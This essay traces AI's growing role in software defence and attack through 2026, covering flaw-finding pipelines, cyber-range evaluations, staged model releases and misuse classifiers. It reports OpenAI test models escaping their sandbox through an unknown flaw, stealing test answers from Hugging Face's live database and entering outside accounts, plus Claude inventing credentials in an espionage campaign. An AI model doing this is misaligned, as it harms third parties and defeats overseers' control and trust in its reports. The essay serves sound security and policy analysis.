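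In its next large project, OpenAI automated much of that human work in the search itself. OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root*, published on November 4, 2026, describes an automatic pipeline that searched the Linux kernel for flaws that would let someone with limited access to a computer take complete control of it. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Cyber Developed 948 Linux Exploits* (2026) identifies the model used as a variant of the general model GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI at first offered only to selected security customers.

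The pipeline first looked for flaws. Agents that OpenAI calls scouts went through millions of lines of code to pick out the parts most worth examining. Analyst agents then read those parts closely and flagged logic that looked wrong. At this point the flaws were only suspected, much like those reported by a static analyser.

To confirm suspected flaws in the Linux kernel, OpenAI's system tried to trigger each one in an isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer that can crash without harming anything else. Leong (2026), in *OpenAI Just Found Nearly 1,000 Ways To Gain Root Access In Linux*, reports that it triggered 1,724 flaws. Further agents tested whether each flaw could defeat the kernel's modern protections and give an intruder control, and succeeded with 948. This test matters to defenders as well as attackers, because maintainers with thousands of reports need to know which ones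 to deal with first.

Finally, the pipeline drafted patches for the 948 flaws. The entire run cost $1.2 million at the prices OpenAI charges customers for its models, or a little under $1,300 per flaw. Leong describes OpenAI as having found and fixed nearly 1,000 flaws, but also says the patches were candidates for people to review. The pipeline's proof that the 948 flaws were real is a stronger result than its patches, which may not work.

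OpenAI also found that stronger models find more vulnerabilities. Defenders can therefore expect a better search whenever a better general model comes out, without redesigning the pipeline. But a thorough search with today's model doesn't show that the code is safe from next year's. For example, a flaw known as Bad Epoll was disclosed in July 2026. According to Notebookcheck's *Bad Epoll*, Anthropic's model Mythos had examined the same section of the kernel and found a related flaw, but a human researcher found this one. Drexler wanted defenders to search until they had covered nearly every possible attack. Each advance has turned up more flaws, so it isn't clear from the record so far how close anyone is to that point.

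### What automated patches get wrong

An automatic system usually checks that a patched program still builds, passes its existing tests, and no longer crashes on the input that triggered the flaw. DARPA's final also tested each patch against the crashing inputs that any of the seven teams had found, so a patch that blocked only one way of triggering a flaw was more likely to fail.

Zhang and colleagues measured how much the usual checks miss. They gave two simple patching agents, Claude Code and a small agent made for security patches, a proof of each of the 63 planted flaws. Both agents ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude Code's patches passed the automatic checks for 53 flaws, but human reviewers rejected its patches for 20 of these. The security agent's patches passed the checks for 57 flaws, and reviewers rejected its patches for 26 of them. Generating all the patches cost about $340, while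 reviewing them took two weeks of a person's time. Cheaper models would hardly reduce the cost of patching if people still had to review the patches.

Some faulty patches hid the symptom and left the cause in place. For instance, if a program looped forever, an agent might just limit the number of loops. Others fixed the path that led to the crash but missed another path to the same flaw. In the photograph program, such a patch might check the size when a person opens a file but not when the program makes a thumbnail. Some patches changed what the software did. One for an image library stopped the crash but gave pixels at the edges the wrong colours. A few created new flaws, such as memory that the program never released.

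The finalists' own systems varied widely in how accurate their patches were. About 84% of the patches Team Atlanta submitted were accurate, compared with 79% of Trail of Bits', 32% of Theori's and 23% of another team's. Shellphish, a university team, reached 100% by filtering its patches very strictly, for example by fuzzing each repaired program for five minutes before submitting the patch. Zhang and colleagues warn that Shellphish's perfect score also reflects which flaws it happened to patch. Strict filtering can make the submitted patches more trustworthy, but it leaves more flaws unrepaired.

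Stronger models had not solved the problem by mid-2026. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on six serious flaws disclosed that spring, including ones in Google Chrome and the Linux kernel. They varied the instructions and whether the model had to produce a patch in one attempt or could keep revising it until it passed a checking program. A patch counted as a success only if it closed every known way of exploiting the flaw and made no mistaken change to how the software behaved.

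Both models had a low success rate by this standard. The title of an interview with one of the researchers, *Half of the AI patches don't work with Keith Hoodlet* (Bressers, 2026), gives the rough failure rate. As in DARPA's contest, the models' patches often covered only some of the vulnerable paths or added fragile checks that satisfied the tests. Mierczuk and colleagues concluded that a highly automated patching system was more likely to change the software's behaviour, add a flaw or hide one than to fix the flaw it was given. They also illustrated the limits of AI-generated repairs with two patches from OpenAI's Patch the Planet programme.

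This conclusion is probably too pessimistic for ordinary flaws, because the researchers chose complicated ones whose official fixes affected several files or paths through the code. But they relied heavily on the two models to grade each other's patches, and people reviewed the cases where the models disagreed. If both models overlooked the same defect, the true success rate would be even lower.

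AI-written repairs get into important software when experts decide which ones to accept. TechSpot (2026) reports that the number of security flaws fixed in each Linux kernel release rose from about 500 to nearly 2,000 as AI tools found more of them. In November Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still oversees it, credited AI fixes with most of the progress in the latest version, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says that AI fixes drove most of the progress*. One part of the kernel received more AI-written fixes than bug reports. But kernel maintainers know their code unusually well. A small project with one volunteer may have nobody who can spot a subtly wrong patch.

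### When each job became dependable

By about 2016, machines could dependably find simple crashing flaws if people had set up the tests. Dependably finding flaws that require an understanding of the code took another decade. General models found their first few of these in 2024 and, in August 2025, most of the flaws DARPA had planted, but they didn't find large numbers of real ones until 2026. "Dependably" here means that a search of a large program will turn up serious flaws, though not necessarily all of them.

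When a flaw caused a crash, proving that it was real took almost no extra work, so this could be done reliably as soon as fuzzing was reliable. Showing that a flaw would give an intruder control was much harder to automate, but OpenAI's run did so on a large scale in November 2026. For flaws that cause no crash, somebody still has to decide what the program should do.

Fixing flaws is the hardest job to put a date on. By August 2025 models could make simple repairs, such as adding a missing check close to where a program crashed. No result through November 2026 shows a system that can dependably repair complicated flaws without expert review. OpenAI's newest security model may well patch better than the models tested in the spring, but a count of generated patches can't show whether it does. OpenAI wrote in June that the bottleneck had moved from finding vulnerabilities to patching them.

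Over the same period, the systems changed from the specialised services of 2016 to the pipelines of the 2025 finalists, which combined conventional tools with general models. A year later, OpenAI's pipeline gave most of the work to agents running one adapted general model. These agents chose where to look and what to try, but the pipeline was still a service because its job ended with a list of flaws and patches. Software defence has therefore followed the same course as mathematics.

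This partly supports the view that bounded services would arrive first. Useful defensive services did come before unified autonomous agents, and fuzzers came long before them. But the recent improvement came from general models, so defenders got their best tools from the same advances that made agents more capable.

The order in which these abilities developed also works against defenders, because an intruder only needs to find and exploit a flaw, while a defender must also repair it correctly. When the defensive window opened therefore depends on what counts as a capable security service. It opened between August 2025 and the middle of 2026 if finding and proving flaws is enough. If the service must repair complicated flaws without expert help, the window had still not opened by November 2026, although models could already do everything an intruder needs.

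## When AI became able to attack autonomously

Breaking into an organisation usually requires exploiting more than one flaw. An intruder who gets into one computer still has to learn what else is on the network, gain access to other machines and reach whatever is worth stealing. This can take skilled people days or weeks.

AI can do varying amounts of this work. At the low end, it answers questions or writes a short program, and a person does the rest. A more capable system completes single steps without help, such as retrieving a protected file from one machine, but a person decides what to attempt next. A system that runs a whole operation needs only a target and an aim, and it chooses and carries out every step itself, though it can still be a bounded service in Drexler's sense.

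The previous section dated defensive tools both by when they first worked and by when they became dependable. Attacks count as dependable once most attempts succeed. That date depends on the target, since an unguarded practice network is much easier to take over than a company whose staff are watching for intruders.

### Tests on simulated networks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested the hacking ability of AI models since 2023. It tests single steps of an attack with "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve hidden text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the best models of early 2024 could barely complete exercises for beginners, and no model completed an expert-level one before April 2025. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, announced on April 7, 2026, succeeded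 in 73% of its attempts at expert-level exercises.

AISI also estimates time horizons, much as METR does, but for security tasks and at an 80% success rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that these horizons were doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported in May that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had then exceeded even the faster trend.

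Nobody knows by how much they exceeded it, because the tests had become too easy. AISI had only six tasks that it expected to take an expert more than eight hours. Mythos Preview solved all six every time, and GPT-5.5 solved five of them every time. AISI had even limited how much text the models could process on each task, to keep the results comparable with those of older models. Without the limit, success rates were too high to calculate a horizon. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI had timed experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on estimates for the rest.

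METR's data imply a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general since late 2024, close to AISI's figure of 4.7 months. Hacking ability therefore seems to have grown along with programming ability, without requiring a separate breakthrough.

AISI tests whole operations on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with weaknesses arranged so that each step of an attack makes the next one possible. One range, "The Last Ones", imitates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack takes 32 steps and ends in control of the entire network. AISI estimates that an expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts the cost of a full-length attempt with Claude Opus 4.6 at roughly $85.

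Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average and never finished. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, and averaged 22 steps. GPT-5.5 also finished in three of ten attempts. AISI then received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which by May had finished in six of ten attempts. That version was also the first model to finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which involves the kind of computers that control industrial equipment. It did so in three of ten attempts. AISI later described that April's advances as among the largest it had seen.

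A small gain in per-step reliability can double the number of completed attacks. If all 32 steps were equally hard and the model had one try at each, it would need a success rate of about 96.3% per step to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98.4% to finish six in ten. These figures are illustrative, because the real steps differ in difficulty and models can retry them.

The ranges were easier than most real targets. Models started with access to the network, no defenders were watching, the networks lacked common defensive software, and models weren't penalized for actions that would normally set off an alarm. In April AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended and vulnerable networks once it was inside. When a model stalled partway, AISI also couldn't tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or had failed to keep track of a long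 plan.

A harder test followed within months. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reported on December 1 that two models had solved "Zero Energy", AISI's hardest range, a hardened network in which nobody had planted a flaw. One model broke in on every run, according to fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network*. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which advises British organisations on computer security, warned in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the result was "a significant step up in cyber capability".

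Zero Energy had no planted flaw, so the models had to find a way through that nobody had prepared, whereas the designers of the earlier ranges had guaranteed one. If the standard is that most attempts succeed, AI could take over an unguarded, vulnerable network by May 2026 and could at least break into a hardened one by December. But a hardened network has fewer openings, and a real company may also have people who notice an intruder and respond.

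### The espionage campaign of 2025

Evidence from real attacks is less clear, because victims and investigators have to reconstruct what happened. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and spent ten days tracing. Anthropic had high confidence that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a small number of them.

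Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work. People chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. At its peak, Claude made thousands of requests, often several a second, a rate no human team could match. It also reported login details it had made up, and sometimes presented public information as secrets it had uncovered. Anthropic regarded such errors as a remaining obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

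Several specialists doubted the company's account of how autonomous Claude had been. Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* quotes Katerina Mitrokotsa, a professor of cybersecurity at the University of St. Gallen, who found the 90% figure hard to accept because people had to correct Claude's mistakes. She thought ordinary automation could have produced similar savings. Seun Ajao, who teaches AI at Manchester Metropolitan University, found many of the details plausible but thought the account as a whole was probably overstated. Mike Wilkes, an adjunct professor at Columbia and New York University, called the attacks themselves trivial but thought it was new that the AI largely directed the sequence of steps.

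The AI researcher Yann LeCun went further in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts*, accusing Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments will regulate open-source models out of existence. His charge about motive doesn't show that the figures are wrong, but they come from Anthropic's own records, and Anthropic sells the model.

If the disputed percentage is the share of the operators' working time that Claude replaced, and Claude did its part almost instantly, then at 80 to 90% the same operators could run roughly five to ten campaigns in the time that one used to take, and at 50% they could run two. On either figure, people still chose the targets and made the main decisions, so Claude did more than complete single steps but less than run a whole operation.

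### The breach of Hugging Face

The first well-documented case of AI running a whole operation against a real company came ten months later, and nobody had ordered the attack. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, announced on July 16, 2026 that an autonomous system had broken into part of its infrastructure, and that it did not yet know whose system it was. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes agents that took many thousands of actions and spread through several internal systems over a weekend. They accessed a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but Hugging Face found no sign that they had tampered with its public models or datasets.

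Five days later, OpenAI (2026) announced that the attacking models were its own. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable internal prototype were being tested on hacking. To measure their maximum ability, OpenAI had made them less likely to refuse such work and left out its usual safeguards. The test environment had no direct internet access, but the models got out through a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and took them from its live database. OpenAI also found that the models had got into four accounts on four other services during the incident.

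This incident had some of what AISI's ranges lacked, because Hugging Face was a working company with real defences. Those defences did not keep the agents out, but they flagged the intrusion, and Hugging Face's staff had begun to contain it before OpenAI got in touch. OpenAI took the incident as a sign that abilities measured in tests carry over to real systems. One breach cannot establish how often such attacks would succeed, and the models had fewer restrictions than the versions customers use.

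There were other escapes that summer. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), a report for the news site The Record, says that models from Google, Anthropic and Meta, as well as OpenAI, reached real-world systems during security tests. Most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

The breach also bears on Drexler's inference that a system built for a bounded task will stay on it. OpenAI's models had a bounded task and were, by the company's description, "hyperfocused" on it. They broke into another company's computers because that was a way to complete the task. A limited goal evidently does not limit the means used to achieve it, so a service stays bounded only if there are dependable restrictions on what it can reach. Here the restriction was ordinary software, which had a flaw, as most software does.

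### The rise in attacks in autumn 2026

By autumn, attackers with fewer resources were using agents too. On November 24 the NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, a warning summarised in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). The attackers used agent software written for authorised security testing, and ran it on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. Attackers reportedly used one such tool to compromise the European Commission in October.

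The NCSC found these agents faster, cheaper and more exhaustive than people working without them. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their tools gave them nothing that a typical attacker couldn't already get. They were also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though the agency warned that later versions might be stealthier. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

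In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain and the United States, warned that AI would transform cyberattack and defence within months. Software makers then issued fixes at record rates, but by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that on November 3 Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, still described the rise as something to come, and that experts had not yet seen exploitation of flaws increase in step with their discovery.

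Horne's warning and the one three weeks later are easier to reconcile if they concern different weaknesses. AI had uncovered a great many new flaws in widely used software, but attackers did not yet seem to be exploiting such flaws much more than before. The autumn attacks relied on familiar mistakes, such as a forgotten key that might have gone unnoticed for years but that an agent can find in minutes.

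These attacks began to increase about five months after a model first finished The Last Ones. The autumn attackers were mostly doing easier work with weaker models, so that interval does not measure how long the strongest abilities take to spread. The increase shows that AI can make attacks more common even when it can only do what a competent human attacker could.

### Defence and offence by date

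The table sets these events beside the defensive results from the previous section.

| Date | Defence | Offence |
|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Machines in DARPA's contest find, prove and fix flaws in simplified programs | The same machines attack their rivals' copies of the programs |
| October 2024 | A general model finds a serious flaw in the database program SQLite | No model has completed an expert-level hacking exercise |
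| August to September 2025 | DARPA's seven finalists together find 86% of planted flaws and patch 68% | Claude does much of the work in an espionage campaign, while people make the main decisions |
| April to May 2026 | Claude Code has found five confirmed flaws in the Linux kernel | Mythos Preview takes over an unguarded simulated network, first in three attempts out of ten, then in six |
| June to July 2026 | An adapted GPT-5.5 helps find hundreds of bugs in a week; Hugging Face uses AI to detect an intrusion | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
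| November to December 2026 | OpenAI's pipeline proves that 948 kernel flaws are exploitable and drafts patches for people to review | The NCSC reports a rise in attacks by agents; two models solve AISI's hardest range |

Defenders used fuzzers to automate the search for flaws years before attackers did. But attackers can run fuzzers too, and finding a flaw takes the same work whether the aim is to fix it or exploit it.

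It is harder to say whether attackers or defenders were first able to show that a flaw gives an intruder control. DARPA's machines did this for both attack and defence in 2016, but only on simplified programs. The largest result on real software came from a defender, OpenAI, in November 2026. But by April that year models were already completing most expert-level exercises, which include exploiting flaws, and in July they used unknown flaws to break into a real company. Offence probably gained this ability slightly before defence, or at about the same time.

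Only defenders need to repair flaws, and models still could not dependably make complicated repairs by the end of 2026.

Defenders got much better in 2026 at detecting intruders and working out what had happened. At Hugging Face, a language model sorted through security alerts and helped flag the breach. Analysis agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events and reconstructed the attack in hours, rather than the days the company would normally have expected. People still decided how to respond, replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt the affected machines.

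Attackers were first to automate a whole operation. By July 2026 AI could start outside a company and reach the target data without anyone directing it. No defensive system could yet find a flaw, repair it correctly, install the repair and deal with any intruder without expert help. Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thought ideas for autonomous defence were not yet mature enough to rely on, and expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term.

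Chismon started from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that all offensive problems are technical problems. Defenders have to solve technical problems too, but they also have to keep an organisation running. An attacker's agent can usually try again after a mistake, but a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's records may do more damage than the intruder would have. Defenders therefore have good reason to keep people involved even when their models are as capable as the attackers'.

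### The same model on both sides

Attackers and defenders often used the same models. In August 2025, DARPA's finalists were renting Claude to find and repair software flaws. The following month, Anthropic detected spies using Claude, and its investigators then used Claude extensively to analyse what the spies had done. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in AISI's tests the following spring, and in June an adapted version was searching open-source software for flaws on behalf of its maintainers. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a test of whether frontier models could find configuration mistakes in the institute's own research systems.

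This overlap is not surprising, because attackers and defenders both need a model that can read unfamiliar code, find what its programmers overlooked and test whether the weakness is real. A model that can do this can be used for attack or defense. A gap of a month or two between defensive and offensive results mostly reflects when people tried each task and published the outcome. The gap between the capabilities themselves has been close to zero since general models became the main tools for this work.

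The previous section dated the start of the defensive window to between August 2025 and mid-2026, if finding and proving flaws is enough to open it. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign about a month after the earlier date, and the breach of Hugging Face came within weeks of the later one. If the spies' use of Claude depended too much on people to count as equal capability, these dates allow a window of at most eleven months, from August 2025 to July 2026.

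A second laboratory soon caught up. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that sceptics of Anthropic's alarm about Mythos Preview pointed to GPT-5.5, which matched it on a range of security tests. AISI's April results give this some support, although the newer version of Mythos Preview did better in May.

Safeguards that make AI models harder to misuse can also block defenders responding to an attack, leaving them with a weaker model than the attacker's. When Hugging Face began to investigate the breach, its staff sent the records of the attack to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines. OpenAI's models had carried out the attack without those safeguards.

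A defender of Drexler could object that all this covers only the last year or so. From 2016 to 2025, software security developed in roughly the order that the services-first premise predicts. Fuzzers, which are bounded defensive tools, were helping developers fix flaws on a large scale while general models were still poor agents, and no well-documented case of AI doing most of the work in a large attack appeared until 2025.

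This is a fair reply, and it is the best historical case for the premise in this field. But the premise requires services strong enough to protect people, and fuzzers were not. The 23-year-old flaw that Carlini found with Claude Code had remained in the kernel throughout the period when defenders were ahead. The first tool that could find it was a general model that attackers were already using.

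## Giving defenders the strongest models first

Even if attackers and defenders need the same model, defenders can get ahead if its developer gives it to them first. This is the "readily could" version of Drexler's premise, in which services come first because people arrange it that way. Several laboratories tried this in 2026, which gives some idea of how long the arrangement can last.

### The adaptation buffer

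The AI policy researcher Helen Toner calls this kind of interval an "adaptation buffer" in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The essay replies to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous models away from malicious users indefinitely. Training the world's best model keeps getting more expensive, but once somebody has reached a given level of ability, matching it quickly becomes cheaper. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster may run on a good gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner therefore expects that any attempt to contain a fixed ability permanently would become steadily more invasive and less effective. But until the ability spreads, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

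Toner describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Laboratories can delay wide release, or researchers can forecast a dangerous ability earlier so that preparation starts sooner. If the forecast is good enough, the buffer can begin before anyone has the ability, whereas a defensive window begins only when defenders have a working tool. Much of the preparation doesn't need AI. Toner suggests, for example, teaching the operators of critical infrastructure about the attacks they are likely to face, and planning how the economy would recover from a large one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged more work of this kind, because controlling which systems people develop and how they spread gets harder as the number of developers grows.

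Toner's argument covers only people who misuse AI. She is much less confident that adaptation would protect anyone from AI systems that escape human control, because people have never dealt with machines more capable than themselves. Drexler wanted his defences to work against both threats.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not offer it to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that the model could surpass all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that the company still had to develop safeguards to block the model's most dangerous outputs. Anthropic expected such abilities to spread soon, possibly to less careful developers.

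Anthropic gave the model to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and the bank JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to search for flaws in their own programs and in open-source ones. Anthropic also promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The choice of partners makes sense because a repair by Apple or Microsoft protects everyone who installs the update.

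The model soon found old flaws in well-tested programs. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the flaw.

In its first progress report, also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced on May 22 that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries much of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of that severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Claude Opus 4.6.

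Outsiders couldn't check the total of 10,000 because the partners were keeping most details secret until users had installed the fixes. A separate search of more than 1,000 open-source projects gives a better idea of how reliable the model's findings are. Mythos Preview reported 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them as high or critical. Human reviewers, most of them from six outside security firms, had examined 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 90.6% were real flaws, but only 62.4% were as severe as the model had estimated. At that rate, the 6,202 would include nearly 3,900 serious flaws, which is still a very large number for volunteers to fix. Maintainers had so far repaired only a small share of the flaws reported to them, and some had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

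Anthropic had anticipated this difficulty, warning in its launch announcement that defending the world's computer infrastructure might take years, while AI was likely to advance substantially within months. The company was trying to give defenders a head start that it expected to be shorter than the time they would need to build their defenses.

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more participants in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also received access, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

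### How far ahead the model was

Holding back a model helps defenders only if it can do something that public models can't. In June, Epoch AI looked for evidence of this by combining about fifteen sets of hacking tests into a single index. Most of the sets measure how well a model can exploit a flaw. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The two looked equal in some earlier comparisons because those used an early version of Mythos Preview, or tests on which both models scored close to the maximum.

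Epoch could not tell how much better the model was at finding flaws. Among 21 organisations it examined, the number of serious flaws disclosed was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also sharply increased spending on finding flaws, and older models might have found many of the same ones on the same budget. The security company AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had publicised, though recognising a flaw may be much easier than finding it in an entire program. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a heavily audited program that other AI tools had already scanned. Epoch thought the model's main advantages in this work were probably that it raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws mattered most, both of which save reviewers time.

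If Epoch is right, exploitation had improved most, so the restriction did keep a new ability from attackers. Defenders gained less from exclusive access, because much of their progress may have come from money and attention that they could also have spent on public models. Anthropic's customers, for instance, used the public model Claude Opus 4.7 to fix more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, mostly in their own code.

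### General release after nine weeks

On June 9, nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to everyone. Approved defenders got Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the safeguards on hacking.

These safeguards consist mainly of classifiers, separate AI systems that check for signs of misuse. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead. The classifiers also cover biology, chemistry and attempts to copy the model's abilities, and together they affected fewer than 5% of sessions. On June 2, Anthropic wrote that it did not have strong enough safeguards for such a release and that, to its knowledge, no other developer did either. By June 9 it considered its own strong enough. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal way around the safeguards without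 finding one, although AISI made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thought complete protection was probably impossible, and aimed to make any successful method slow and costly enough that Anthropic could catch the people using it.

Attackers could now reach the model, so defenders' head start depended on how long the classifiers could block misuse. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to block every foreign national from using either version. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company could comply only by disabling both versions for all customers, so approved defenders lost Mythos 5 too. Anthropic believed the government had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards. It said the demonstration had revealed only a few minor flaws that were already known and that other public models could also find.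 Anthropic later restored both versions, but the episode shows that defenders who rely on privileged access can lose it suddenly.

### OpenAI's vetted users

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in April. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes three levels of access as of May. Ordinary customers got the standard safeguards. For defenders OpenAI had vetted, the model refused fewer requests to review code, study malicious software or test fixes. A smaller group could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained mainly to refuse fewer security requests, rather than to be more skilled at security work.

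In August OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its programme for defenders, and divided it into two tiers. Daybreak Blue removes some of the safeguards around the company's general models, while Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security. According to OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026), the new GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95% of a set of advanced hacking requests. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with ordinary access and 2% with Blue. Blue therefore makes almost no difference to the riskiest requests, though it is useful for everyday defensive work. OpenAI controls access to both tiers by verifying users' identities, monitoring what they do and requiring legal assurances.

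Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders had complained about how often the leading models refused to help them. OpenAI expanded defenders' access days after delaying its next model, Astra, which had reached what the company considers a critical level of hacking ability in tests.

Vetting users doesn't address every danger. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry extra risk from misalignment as well as misuse. Restricting release also doesn't prevent accidents from a laboratory's internal testing, such as the breach of Hugging Face.

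### Z.ai's two weeks

OpenAI and Anthropic can restrict a model for as long as they like because it stays on computers they control. The Chinese company Z.ai publishes its models' weights, the parameters needed to run them. On August 14 it announced that it would wait about two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that selected security partners would have access in the meantime. The Reuters journalists Baptista and Chen (2026) quote Gabriel Wagner, an AI governance researcher at Concordia AI, who believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as a reason for delaying open weights.

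Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by training GLM-5.2 further. It deliberately trained the new model to find flaws, but its description of the model, *GLM-5.3*, says that hacking ability "developed faster than we expected". The score on ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting real flaws, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%.

*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts Z.ai's two-week delay with the lasting registration requirements of OpenAI and Anthropic. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the model once the weights were public. Two weeks may be long enough to test a model, but Anthropic reports that patching a single serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes that long on average, so defenders could not have done much with their early access before everyone else had the model too.

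### The defenders who were left out

The security researcher Joshua Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, argued that restricted release was holding back defenders rather than attackers. Attackers who use a commercial model risk exposing their methods and targets, because the company keeps records. After Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, attackers could run a capable model privately and train it to accept any request. Saxe wrote soon afterwards, while the government's order still kept defenders from using Mythos 5. He wanted developers to get the best models to defenders everywhere, even if attackers sometimes got access too. He expected defenders to benefit more from wide access, because they had been fixing AI-discovered flaws much faster than attackers had been exploiting new ones.

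Anthropic's own figures support part of this complaint. In June the company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, but its programme had only about 200 participants. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* (2026) described the original scheme as limited to "a few major technology companies".

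The best reply is that most people don't need to search for flaws themselves if the makers of their software do it. This works for Windows or Firefox, but it doesn't help a hospital with programs its own staff wrote or with an account key somebody forgot to delete. The attackers of autumn 2026 mostly relied on mistakes like the forgotten key. But defenders can find many of these mistakes with ordinary public models, so being denied Mythos probably did them less harm than Saxe feared.

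Withholding Mythos also still kept some hacking ability from attackers in June. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that the open model GLM-5.2 was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, which is much weaker than Mythos. Saxe's case gets stronger as open models improve, because a restriction then keeps less from attackers but hinders defenders as much as before.

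Both companies have since widened access. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced $35 million in credits for groups that help open-source maintainers. In October, the company opened a programme that security teams can apply to, with three levels of access.

### Rivals who catch up

A lab can hold back only its own model. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months. Epoch's estimate implies a similar gap, since a developer exactly on the trend would reach the level of Mythos Preview around November 2026, seven months after its announcement.

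Some reports suggest that rivals caught up much sooner. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported on June 23 that an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber outperformed Mythos 5 on key benchmarks. This is a little hard to reconcile with Epoch's finding, less than two weeks earlier, that GPT-5.5 was well behind Mythos Preview, although OpenAI had updated its security model in the meantime. In August, Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can trigger known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Mythos 5.

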